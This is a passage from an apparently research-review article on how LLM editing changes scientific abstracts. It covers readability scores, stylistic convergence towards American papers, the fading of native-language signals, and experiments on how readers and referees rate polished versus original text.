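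The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020. The words got longer and the sentence structure simpler, as in the published abstracts of 2024. The changes went in the same direction with three other LLMs, several versions of ChatGPT, three prompts and two more samples of abstracts. Abstracts by native English speakers also changed in this way. LLM polishing can therefore produce the pattern regardless of the writer's native language, but the experiment cannot show how much of the change in published abstracts came from polishing. Hubarava and Ineichen list machine translation, changes in editorial practice and stylistic fashion as other possible contributors.

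None of the before-and-after studies identifies which papers were LLM-assisted, so each reports an average over authors who used an LLM and authors who did not. If LLMs had rewritten half of the non-native abstracts on arXiv, an average rise of 0.88 would mean a rise of about 1.8 in the rewritten ones. In ophthalmology, the spread of scores widened after 2023, as one would expect if some authors had changed their writing a lot and others hardly at all. But marker words were only weakly associated with lower Flesch scores (a correlation of −0.127).

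The studies also infer who is a native speaker. Dalaman and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's guesses against the country of the author's first degree, and 11 did not match. Classifying authors by name counts a Chinese American born in California as non-native. The ophthalmology study used addresses, which misclassify migrants, as they do in the country comparisons of LLM use. Both kinds of error probably make the groups look more alike than they are. Lin and colleagues required name and institution to agree, which separates the groups more accurately but leaves out migrants and international teams.

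The make-up of the groups may also have changed. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, studied 109,393 articles in *PLOS ONE*. Among papers with a first author in a non-English-speaking country, the share with a co-author in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8 to 12.2 per cent. If the same happened on arXiv, some teams that would once have been "mixed" are now "non-native", so the comparison over time is not quite like for like.

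Apart from the conference papers, all these scores come from abstracts. Abstracts have tight word limits, which encourage strings of nouns, and authors polish them more than the rest of the paper. We can learn little about the Methods section, where LLM use is lowest, from an abstract that has become harder to read. Ben-Zion and colleagues measured the length of full texts, but not their readability. Between 2022 and 2025, articles grew by 8.9 per cent for non-native first authors and by 5.3 per cent for native ones.

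### Greater sophistication or a decline in readability

Researchers who found much the same thing have described it in opposite terms.

| Study | Non-native authors | Native authors | How the researchers describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalaman and colleagues | ARI 0.88 above forecast | ARI 0.56 above forecast | An increase in "writing sophistication" |
| Neubauer and colleagues | Flesch down 0.304 a month | Flesch down 0.095 a month | A decline in readability |
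| Bao and colleagues | Flesch down | Flesch down, similar level | Abstracts harder to understand |
| Lin and colleagues | Words 0.1 characters longer, relative to native authors | Comparison group | Denser prose with a "double edge" |

Although a higher ARI means harder text, Dalaman and colleagues call the changes "improvements" and say that non-native speakers made the greatest gains. They reason that academic prose tends to be sophisticated, so a high ARI often reflects a skilled writer, though they add that it need not mean better writing. They also accept that the new abstracts require better English of the reader and may exclude non-specialists.

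Higher scores may partly reflect more sophisticated writing, since an LLM can give a writer with a small vocabulary a more exact word, such as "attenuate" for "make smaller". But a formula cannot distinguish this from changing "use" to "utilize", which adds nothing. The ARI also does not seem to track command of English. Over the whole arXiv sample, presumed native teams averaged 17.8 and non-native teams 18.0. If a high score showed skill, non-native teams would have written better English than native teams on average, and their lead would now be growing. The score more likely reflects the LLMs' own style, since polishing lengthened native speakers' words too.

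Other researchers cite Prakash and colleagues (2025) for readability improvements among non-native authors, especially in countries whose languages are very different from English. Here too, it is unclear whether "improvement" means a rise in the ARI, as it does for Dalaman and colleagues, or a fall. The finding conflicts with the ophthalmology result unless "improvement" means more complex text.

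### Do the formulas suit expert readers?

A harder score means papers are less readable only if these formulas measure difficulty for the people who read scientific papers. Doubts about this predate ChatGPT. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2016) summarised a paper in which James Hartley argued that the Flesch measure was outdated, unreliable and often used inappropriately.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch score had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings and the ARI 0.10, so they accounted for about 8 per cent and 1 per cent of the variation. With only 60 summaries, each correlation could easily be off by 0.25. Readers gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the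 formulas put it at college level or above. The summary used long technical terms but explained them with phrases such as "a very serious lung disease", and the formulas don't take explanations into account.

These summaries were for the general public. A specialist would not need the explanation, and the formulas misjudge difficulty for specialists in a different way. An ophthalmologist reads "photocoagulation" many times a week, but its seven syllables make a text count as harder in the Flesch formula. The Dale-Chall formula, which Bao and colleagues also used, treats a word as difficult if it is not among 3,000 that American nine- and ten-year-olds know.

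The best evidence on whether readability scores reflect actual reading comes from eye tracking. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025), Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 360 native and 278 non-native English speakers as they read *Guardian* articles, either in the original or in a version simplified by language teachers. The two versions had the same content, so the researchers could test whether the change in a formula's score predicted how much faster people read the simplified one. Flesch, the ARI and most other formulas predicted this poorly for both native and non-native readers.

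But average word length was a good predictor on its own, as was how common the words were. This makes the changes in abstracts harder to dismiss, because longer words account for most of them. The change is not trivial either. An increase of 0.19 characters per word would account for the whole 0.88 rise in the ARI among non-native teams on arXiv, and that is also the difference between the original *Guardian* articles (4.91) and the simplified ones (4.72). Simplification saved native readers 12 milliseconds per word and non-native readers 32, but it also shortened sentences by about four words, so shorter words account for only part of the saving. If longer words do slow people down, they probably most affect readers who, like many of the authors, learned English as a second language.

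This may not carry over to scientists reading in their own field, for two reasons. First, long words slow readers partly because they tend to be rare, and a technical term is not rare to someone who uses it daily. This applies less to general words such as "subsequently", which are the kind that LLMs add. Second, the best predictor of reading ease overall was surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is after the words before it. An LLM writes by choosing probable next words, so its edits might make a text more predictable while also making the words longer. The studies of abstracts measured word length but not surprisal.

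## Whether papers now sound alike

Two groups of authors can change in the same direction without their writing becoming more alike, as happened with the ARI scores on arXiv. Counts of marker words and measures of lexical diversity were also inconclusive, so researchers have to compare texts with one another to find out whether papers now sound alike.

### Similarity to American papers

The largest study is by Filimonovic and colleagues, who took 5.65 million English-language articles published between 2021 and 2024, each with at least one author at an institution in a non-English-speaking country. They ran every title and abstract through SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, which converts a text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar wording and subject matter get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle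 between them:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₇₆₈b₇₆₈) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The team compared each article with every article from the same field and year whose authors were all based in the US, then averaged the scores. For example, the score for a Swiss chemistry paper from 2022 was its average similarity to US chemistry papers from 2022.

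They began with 65 words associated with ChatGPT and kept those that had become at least four times as common in a field between 2021 and 2024. They flagged a paper as LLM-assisted if its title or abstract contained at least one of these words. They then measured how much closer flagged papers were to US papers than unflagged papers in the same journal and year were, and how this gap changed over time.

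The gap was the same in 2021 and 2022. Relative to 2022, it was 0.0015 larger in 2023 and 0.004 larger in 2024, on a similarity scale where the average score was 0.82 and the standard deviation was 0.03. The 2024 increase is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, enough to move a paper from the middle of the ranking to roughly the 55th percentile. Papers with a co-author in an English-speaking country scored 0.003 higher than those without one.

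The effect was largest in engineering and technology (0.5 per cent in 2024) and smallest in the social sciences (0.2 per cent). It also varied by type of team.

| Papers | Increase by 2023 | Increase by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors all in one country | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Authors in several countries | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| One country, language distant from English | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| One country, language close to English | 0.001 | 0.004 |
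| Several countries, none English-speaking | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Several countries, at least one English-speaking | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Lower-impact journals | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Higher-impact journals | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The first six rows fit the idea that LLMs help most where authors had the least help with their English. Filimonovic and colleagues also report a stronger effect in lower-impact journals, where they think authors have less access to professional editing. But the two journal estimates are the same to three decimal places, so any difference is tiny.

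### What the similarity score picks up

An embedding reflects a text's topic as well as its author's style, so similarity can change when topics do. In the life sciences, average similarity to US papers fell in 2023, just as LLM use was spreading, but the fall disappeared when the team left out medicine. The team suspects that Covid-19 had given researchers everywhere the same subject for two years, and that papers became less alike as the pandemic receded.

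Comparing papers within the same journal and year removes shifts like this one, which affect a whole journal, but not differences between papers in the same issue. If authors who work on machine learning use LLMs more than other engineers do, and machine learning is also especially popular with US engineers, flagged papers would look more American because of their topic. The study also does not follow the same authors over time. In 2021 the flagged papers were by people who liked words such as "delve", and by 2024 many were by people who had used ChatGPT.

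A single keyword is weak evidence that an author used an LLM, and many LLM-assisted papers contain no keywords. Flagged papers made up only 6 per cent of the sample. Even if all of them were from 2024, they would be about 22 per cent of that year's papers, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM use in biomedical abstracts that year at 31 per cent. The comparison group therefore contains many LLM-assisted papers, which probably makes the measured effect too small. However, when Filimonovic and colleagues required two keywords, the effect shrank, and in 2023 it disappeared. A stricter rule should pick out heavier LLM use and show a larger effect, so this result weakens the case for convergence in 2023, though an effect remained in 2024.

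Changing the American benchmark made less difference. The results were much the same when the team removed flagged US papers from the benchmark, and when they compared everything with US papers from 2021. So the effect does not arise only because Americans and everyone else now use the same chatbot. The effect was much larger when the benchmark was US papers in the top tenth of journals, but those papers may already resemble one another more, which would make them easier to match.

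Another possible problem is the length of the abstracts. Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that cosine similarity can depend heavily on text length if the embedding model has not been trained to judge sentence similarity. When they cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and then to their first 150, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968, although the authors and topics had not changed. They also re-examined an earlier finding by Liu that conservative users had begun to sound more alike after ChatGPT. Replacing every comment with a random one of the same length reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

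Liu and Shu did not test SciBERT or scientific abstracts, but the warning concerns models used without further training, which is how Filimonovic and colleagues used SciBERT. The effect Filimonovic and colleagues found is a sixteenth of the one Liu and Shu produced by changing length alone. They adjusted for the number of authors but not for the length of the abstract, and a longer abstract is more likely to contain a keyword and be flagged. Length could have produced some of the convergence, or hidden some of it if LLMs shortened the abstracts they edited. The random-replacement test would be easy to run on abstracts and would probably settle the matter.

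The warning also applies to the average of 0.82, which does not by itself show that papers around the world are already nearly identical. Unrelated texts can also get high scores in embeddings of this kind. Random pairs of Reddit comments averaged 0.924 in one model and 0.111 in another, so we can learn little from an average score unless we know how the same model scores unrelated texts.

### Seniority, gender and native language

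Cong and Zhu (2024), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, looked at whether groups of researchers had come to write more alike. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT with six different prompts, which asked for clarity, formality, objectivity, readability, correct grammar or all of these at once. They trained classifiers to tell the originals from the rewrites. The classifiers were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time on abstracts not used in training. They were poor at identifying which prompt GPT-3.5 had followed, and correctly labelled only 18 per cent of the grammar corrections.

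The classifiers, applied to 627,384 papers from 2021 to 2023, found that by the end of 2023 GPT had revised the abstracts of 22 per cent of computer science papers, 10 per cent of physics papers and 3.5 per cent of mathematics papers. The rate was nearly three times as high among junior researchers as among senior ones. It was nearly 25 per cent for authors with East Asian names and about 10 per cent for those with Indian names. Men and women used GPT at about the same rate.

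Cong and Zhu then tested for convergence in two ways, using word counts instead of embeddings. First, they compared each published abstract with GPT's rewrite of it. After ChatGPT came out, the abstracts of presumed GPT users became more similar to the rewrites, while the similarity didn't change for everyone else. This test is close to circular, since the classifier labels people as GPT users because their abstracts resemble GPT's writing.

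The second test compared groups of authors with each other. Among presumed GPT users, the writing of junior researchers moved towards that of senior researchers, and the writing of non-native authors moved towards that of native authors. This did not happen among non-users. In mathematics, where few authors used GPT, the writing of junior and senior authors hardly converged. The writing of men who used GPT became more like that of men who did not, but the same was not true of women. The study inferred gender from names, which works badly for many romanised Chinese names, so this last result is weak evidence.

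Cong and Zhu show the convergence only in graphs and give no effect sizes. The method also has a flaw that could have produced the pattern by itself. For each group, they averaged the word counts of all abstracts in a given month and discipline and compared the averages. Averages of a few abstracts are noisy, and noise makes two averages look less alike. There were few presumed GPT users before ChatGPT and many by late 2023, so their averages would have become more alike even if nobody's style had changed. The non-users were numerous throughout, so the similarity of their averages would have changed little. Comparing equal numbers of abstracts in every month would have avoided the problem.

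Even taken at face value, the convergence was partial. Junior researchers who used GPT still wrote less like senior researchers than junior non-users did. Cong and Zhu suggest that the weaker writers turned to GPT.

Their rewriting experiment gives firmer evidence because it compares each abstract with an edited version of itself. GPT-3.5 cut abstracts by about 25 per cent when the prompt named one goal and by 11 per cent when it named all of them. On 8 of 11 measures of style, such as length and use of the present tense, the rewrites differed from the originals in the same direction as senior authors' abstracts differed from junior authors'. An LLM can therefore push abstracts on different subjects towards one style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews research suggesting that other companies' models push in a similar direction.

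### Can readers still tell where a paper comes from?

If papers from different countries are becoming more alike, it should be getting harder to guess an author's native language. For *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, two researchers at Nagoya University trained two language models to guess this from arXiv abstracts, choosing among eight languages or varieties, including British and American English. They then tested the models on 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts from three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025.

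The better model was right 72.8 per cent of the time in the first period, 65.0 per cent in the second and 63.3 per cent in the third, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, and the later drop was small enough to be due to chance in both models. The researchers attribute the earlier drop to neural machine translation, which became widely available in 2016.

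The trend varied a lot between languages. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, and so did British ones, whom the models increasingly mistook for Americans. Chinese authors were as easy to identify in 2023–2025 as before, or easier. The researchers speculate that many Chinese authors use Chinese LLMs, which may leave different traces. The figures for individual languages are rough because there were only 50 abstracts per language and period, some of them duplicates.

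The researchers also had LLMs rewrite the abstracts, which made the authors much harder to identify in every period. When GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the share of British ones that one model correctly classified as British fell from 56 to 11 per cent. If authors had LLMs fully rewrite every abstract, much more of the signal would disappear than has so far.

Not all of the change was towards American English. Writers from France, Germany and Italy once used more articles ("the", "a") than East Asian writers, whose languages have none. After 2022 the Europeans' use of articles dropped sharply, towards the level previously typical of East Asians. The researchers suggest that everyone is moving towards a style that LLMs tend to produce. The wider loss of short words in abstracts is consistent with this.

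The best evidence against growing uniformity comes from full texts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* measured how often papers from the same year's conference shared sequences of four words. More papers or longer papers would share more phrases by chance, so the researchers drew 25 papers a year, used the first 2,000 words of each, and repeated the draw 60 times. They also removed the publisher's copyright notice, which had created a false trend by itself. Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had returned to its historical level by 2026. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence lengths did not become more uniform.

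The papers come from one conference in one field. The analysis also did not separate native from non-native authors, so non-native authors could have come to write more like native ones while the papers as a whole stayed just as varied. But if LLMs were leading papers to use the same stock phrases, we would expect shared phrasing to be highest in 2026, when LLM use was presumably at its peak.

### Is a common style a good thing?

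Christian Rutzer, one of Filimonovic's co-authors, thinks that convergence could make science fairer. He told Science|Business, a research-policy news outlet, that writing matters as well as content, and that some native speakers may have succeeded because they had better English, not better content. If LLMs remove that advantage, papers should be judged more on their ideas. He also expects the ideas to become more varied. Much of the literature on labour markets, for instance, concerns the unusually flexible American market, and economists elsewhere could add the experiences of other countries.

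Individual authors probably do benefit, because many researchers in the survey by Amano and colleagues reported being rejected over their English. The similarity scores can't confirm this, since they don't measure whether papers were accepted or what ideas they contain. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with either inclusion or a deeper dependence on one standard.

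Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue against standardisation in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of research in linguistics, psychology and computer science. They argue that LLMs favour common patterns because their basic training is to predict the next word, and that those patterns come mostly from English-speaking, wealthy populations. People who write with LLMs absorb and reproduce these patterns, and their text may then be used to train the next models. They argue that this narrows people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their wording.

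The review's evidence for these claims is stronger for style than for ideas. It cites many studies that found less stylistic variety in LLM-assisted text, but its evidence on ideas comes from experiments in which people did things other than write up research. In one, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike. In another, by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants who used AI suggestions to write about topics such as food produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols.

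It is unclear how far this applies to scientific papers. Most researchers have already chosen the question and run the experiment by the time they ask an LLM for help with the writing, so it has less chance to narrow their ideas than it does in a brainstorming session. But the essay experiment suggests that help with wording can change content too. For example, if an agronomist uses the local name for a way of planting rice and an LLM replaces it with the nearest standard English term, the paper may describe a slightly different practice.

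Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examine the dispute with a mathematical model that covers style alone. Each author has a preferred style, and the LLM has its own. Through repeated use, the author settles on a mixture:

final style = (1 − c) × author's preference + c × LLM's style

Here c, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform, for instance from referees who reward fluent standard prose. In a made-up example, one author chooses "utilize" over "use" 10 per cent of the time, another does so 50 per cent of the time, and the LLM 80 per cent. If c is 0.5, the authors end up at 45 and 65 per cent, and the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 20. If c is 0.9, they end up at 73 and 77 per cent.

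In the model, retraining the LLM on the authors' papers does not shrink the gap between the two authors any further. With c at 0.5 and equal weight on both authors, the LLM drifts to 30 per cent and the authors settle at 20 and 40, still 20 points apart. So the feedback loop that worries Sourati and colleagues would change which style becomes the norm, but the pressure to conform determines how much variety remains. LLMs that adapt to each user can preserve more of it.

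Thejaswi and colleagues then let authors choose how far to conform. Each author gains from sounding clear and fluent but has little reason to consider how the loss of a distinctive voice affects other people, so authors may conform more than is best for everyone. The result depends on how much readers value variety. They value it a great deal in fiction but may value it very little in a Methods section, where shared conventions make the text easier to follow and check.

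For scientific papers, the features of the common style may matter more than how widespread it is. In Cong and Zhu's experiment, GPT-3.5 removed a third or more of the hedge words with each of the six prompts. Removing hedges that are only padding makes a sentence clearer, but removing those that mark real uncertainty makes the claim too strong, which is claim drift.

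## Tests with readers and referees

Writing in the expected style helps an author only if the English affects what referees think of the research. Many non-native researchers believe it does, but their accounts of why journals rejected their papers can't prove it. To test this, researchers have to show people the same research in better and worse English and compare the ratings.

### Does better English make the research look better?

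Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, made two versions of each of four real abstracts in speech and language science. One was in standard academic English. For the other, one native Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese, another translated it back, and the team corrected any errors in the science. These versions were understandable but had odd articles and tenses, as in "there is little study of development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars who knew nothing about the authors then rated the abstracts' scientific quality on a five-point scale.

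The abstracts in faulty English got lower ratings (a coefficient of −1.34, p = 0.048). If the model had the usual logistic form, the odds of a higher rating were about a quarter of those for standard English. But this is weak evidence, because only 37 people rated all four abstracts and another 16 rated some of them. Because of a survey error, half the participants saw every abstract in standard English, so only two abstracts appeared in both versions. Comparing those two alone gave a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance (−0.72, p = 0.21), and only one of them clearly did worse in faulty English. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the results statistically inconclusive. They also made the English worse than that of most non-native scholars they knew, and did not check whether readers had understood the abstracts.

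The better evidence comes from *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023; journal version 2024), a trial of professional editing. It used 30 papers by 22 economics doctoral students in New Zealand, 18 of them non-native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. Eighteen writing experts then judged the writing, and 30 economists judged the research. Each judge saw five original papers and edited versions of five others, without knowing that some had been edited.

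The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.6 standard deviations better written. The economists rated them 0.2 standard deviations better as research, which is 0.4 points on an 11-point scale. Editing also raised the chance that an economist would accept a paper for a conference by 8.4 percentage points, and raised their estimate of its chance of getting into a good journal by 4.1 points. The gains were larger for papers that were poorly written to begin with. Since editing didn't change the research, the economists' ratings of its quality must depend partly on the writing.

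The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper. The trial is therefore better evidence about conference selection and quick rejections by editors than about full peer review, where a referee has time to judge the content separately from the English. An older experiment by Armstrong found the opposite, that experts preferred the worse-written version, but it used the conclusions of only four management papers, and Armstrong edited them himself.

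An LLM may not produce the same gains, because these editors followed a guide that recommended "use" instead of "utilize" and verbs instead of abstract nouns, and LLMs tend to do the reverse. The guide also recommended removing hedges unless the reader might misunderstand without them, which could have made some claims stronger. The editors sent each paper back to the student to check that the meaning hadn't changed, but an author who uses an LLM has to do that check without being asked.

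Better English may not remove every disadvantage either. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* reports that researchers who examined nearly 80,000 peer reviews from a computer science conference found evidence of bias against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken. One of the researchers, Lepp, argues that a referee's bias can come out in other ways once the language stops being a problem.

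Native-like wording seems to have less effect on LLMs that act as referees. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared the scores that six LLMs gave to the same research written in native-like and non-native-like English. The overall rating did not change for any of them, though four gave the native-like version a slightly higher score for clarity.

### Expert readers and polished paragraphs

Miletić and Falk (2026) tested LLM polishing itself in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* Using research on language technology, they combined a study of published papers with an experiment on readers.

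One study compared the full texts of 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with those of 17,501 papers from July 2023 to the end of 2024. About 13 per cent of the words common to both periods had become significantly more or less frequent. Some changes reflected changes in the field, such as the shift from "embedding" to "prompt". Others were stylistic, such as the shifts from "use" to "utilize", "then" to "subsequently" and "good" to "comprehensive".

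To find out which changes LLMs could have caused, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 paragraphs from papers published in 2022, mostly from introductions. They used ten prompts based on those their colleagues and students said they used, such as "Please polish the following text". The words GPT-3.5 added or removed overlapped with the stylistic changes in the published papers but hardly at all with the technical ones. LLMs are therefore a likely cause of the change in style.

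Some words also changed in meaning. "Utilize" used to mean getting the most out of something, but in newer papers it often just means "use". This supports the suspicion that many of the longer words in recent papers worsen readability scores without making the text more precise.

The polished paragraphs had longer words, which people learn later in life, and a less varied vocabulary. They had more commas and fewer brackets, partly because GPT-3.5 often deleted references. A model based on 24 such features explained 29 per cent of the variation between original and polished paragraphs, but only 5.6 per cent between papers from the two periods, as we would expect if many of the later authors used an LLM lightly, on some sections or not at all. GPT-3.5 also cut common short words such as "the" and "of", whereas the later papers had more of them than the earlier ones.

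In the reader experiment, 20 researchers in the field compared 200 original paragraphs with their polished versions, and two people judged each pair. They said which paragraph better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently", and whether their preference was slight or strong. Miletić and Falk scored the answers from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference.

| What readers judged | Average preference for the polished version | Effect size (Cohen's d) | p-value |
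|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.054 |

An effect size of 0.38 is modest. If preferences were normally distributed, about 65 per cent would favour the polished version for clarity. There was no clear difference in trustworthiness.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary polishing. Miletić and Falk ranked the 3,000 pairs by how much GPT-3.5 had changed the style and meaning, and picked their 200 by hand from the top 300. Because the ranking included meaning, the sample may also contain more than its share of paragraphs whose content had changed. Readers could hardly have noticed such a change, since nobody told them which version was the original and they had no data to check it against. Their answers about trustworthiness measure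 how credible the paragraphs sounded, not how accurate they were.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found a clearer effect on trust. They recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, 55 per cent of them fluent non-native speakers of English. The study used 150 abstracts from before ChatGPT, each in three versions: the original, one rewritten by the LLM Llama 3.1 8B, and one the same LLM wrote from the full paper. Readers rated the rewritten abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those written from the full paper lowest.

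Readers trusted the rewritten text more, although the rewriting added no evidence. The added trust may be reasonable if the original was so clumsy that readers doubted sound research, but it is a problem if the clumsy English had made them careful about weak research. We can't tell from the ratings which happened. The published findings also combine native and non-native readers, so they don't show whether polishing helps one group more.

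### Readable abstracts with missing results

Earlier tests in medicine compared an abstract's readability with how well it reported the study. In *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) gave the May 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the full reports of 62 randomised trials from leading journals. They asked each model to write an abstract for every trial, following an 18-item checklist of what a trial abstract should report. Assessors who did not know which abstract was which scored the original and the two generated versions and chose the most readable.

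They picked the GPT-3.5 version in 62 per cent of cases, the authors' own in 31 per cent and the GPT-4 version in 7 per cent. But the authors' abstracts reported much more.

| Abstracts that adequately reported | Authors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 69% | 90% | 60% |
| Main result for each group | 95% | 45% | 19% |
| Size and precision of the effect | 94% | 42% | 16% |
| Harms | 66% | 15% | 13% |
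| Conclusions | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Average checklist score (out of 18) | 11.9 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

Every GPT-3.5 abstract stated a conclusion, but fewer than half gave the size of the effect behind it. Leaving out the confidence intervals and side effects makes an abstract easier to read, but readers then can't judge whether the conclusion is too strong. The checklist scores are weak evidence about today's LLMs, because these models are long out of date and four of GPT-4's abstracts described an unrelated study. The finding about the assessors is more relevant today. Even though they knew the checklist, they found the less informative abstract the most readable in most cases.

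Authors who edit with an LLM can restore results that it leaves out. *Will ChatGPT-4 improve the quality of medical abstracts?* (Gravel, Dion and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2023 study of 24 researchers who were about to submit abstracts to a paediatrics conference. GPT-4 revised each abstract for clarity, and the researchers then wrote a final version, using as much of the revision as they liked. On average, they scored their originals 82 out of 100, the GPT-4 revisions 65 and their final versions 90. They found three major and ten minor factual errors in the revisions, and 18 of the 24 would not have submitted the revision unchanged, mostly because it left out important information.

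Authors who have just rewritten an abstract are likely to think that it has improved. Three of the investigators scored the original and final versions without knowing which was which, and saw an average gain of 1.1 points, compared with 8 in the authors' own scores. Even that small gain may not be due to GPT-4, because any author who looks at an abstract again a day later might improve it.

### Drafts by non-native authors

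Few tests use drafts by non-native authors, and the ones that do are small. In the conference experiment, the average gain by the authors' own scores was 11 points for those moderately comfortable in English, 8 for those quite comfortable and 5 for those very comfortable. Each group had only eight people, and the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

August, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, compared edits to eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan researchers. The edits came from a professional human copyeditor, the free version of Grammarly, and a University of Michigan tool that runs on GPT-4o. Four members of the team sorted every edit and judged whether it improved the text. The table shows the edits for readability, style and flow, but not corrections of grammar and punctuation.

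| Editor | Readability edits | Better | Neutral | Worse | Unclear passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tool | 83 | 51 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Grammarly | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Human copyeditor | 21 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Only 61 per cent of GPT-4o's edits were improvements, compared with 90 per cent of the human editor's. But GPT-4o made many more edits, so it produced 51 improvements to the human's 19. It would be the more useful editor if authors could pick out the good edits, and it is also much cheaper. At the American rates that August and colleagues quote, the human's work on each paper would cost roughly 200 to 280 dollars.

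Authors who used GPT-4o would also have to catch the 12 edits that made the text worse and restore ten pieces of key information that it had deleted, including citations. GPT-4o was prompted to flag unclear text instead of revising it, but it flagged nothing, while the human copyeditor flagged seven passages. An editor who rewrites a passage without knowing what it means has to choose a meaning for the author. August and colleagues admit that they may have favoured the human copyeditor, who worked for their training programme. Eight paragraphs are too few to give reliable percentages.

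Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues (2023), in *Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field*, show how hard it is for authors to pick out the good edits. Six non-native researchers had GPT-3.5 edit 17 of their own paragraphs. One agreed with two of nine changes. Another could not tell whether "moreover" and "furthermore" differed in use. Lingard, a writing scholar, judged many of the edits to be neutral synonym swaps and some to be harmful, such as changing "growing" to "increasingly prevalent". GPT-3.5 also often left the worst problem alone. In one long, tangled sentence, it changed four words but did not untangle it. Its explanations did not help much because it listed only some of its edits, such as two of the ten changes it had made to one sentence.

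These tests used models that are now two or more generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer bad edits. But the bad edits that remain are no easier for an author with limited English to spot, and the author may be less inclined to look for them.

### LLM editors on weak and strong abstracts

A larger experiment used published abstracts instead of rough drafts. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 computer science papers, then paid 297 people with some training in the field to revise either the original abstracts or the GPT-4o ones, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. When participants did not know where an abstract came from, they rated the GPT-4o ones more readable (73.0 out of 100, against 67.9 for the originals) and changed about 63 fewer characters in them.

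The reviewers compared each revised abstract with the published one. They accepted 71 per cent of the revisions that started from GPT-4o text and 73 per cent of those that started from the authors' own text. The difference was not significant, so the GPT-4o abstracts were more readable but not more likely to be accepted. English was the first language of 88.5 per cent of the editors, so the experiment can't show how non-native authors would have revised the same texts.

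Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, went back to these people's keystrokes. They had 869 usable logs with about 236,000 edits, and they scored the abstracts before and after revision on 25 measures of good style. The GPT-4o abstracts had better sentences, which made it easier to see who was doing what and kept their main parts closer together. The human-written abstracts were more coherent, meaning that each sentence connected better with those around it. These differences remained after revision.

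Da Silva and colleagues then asked two much newer LLMs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to edit all 90 original and GPT-4o abstracts. Given a detailed list of what makes an abstract good, the LLMs raised the weaker half from an average of about the 27th percentile to the 47th. The stronger half mostly did not improve, and its coherence fell by 13.9 percentile points.

These results fit the idea that LLMs pull writing towards a common middle, since rewriting everything in one style tends to improve weak texts and worsen strong ones. They also suggest that authors with the weakest English have the most to gain. But the scores came from a program that analysed grammar and word order, not from human readers. The weaker half also included no rough drafts, since every abstract was either published or produced by GPT-4o.

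Da Silva and colleagues also picked 200 places where a person had changed a word, phrase or longer passage, and asked the same two LLMs to improve the same piece of text. The LLMs often made changes across whole sentences, even when the prompt told them to stay within the limits. This may be one reason astronomy papers whose authors declared only language editing contain so many marker words.

### Harder by formula, clearer to readers

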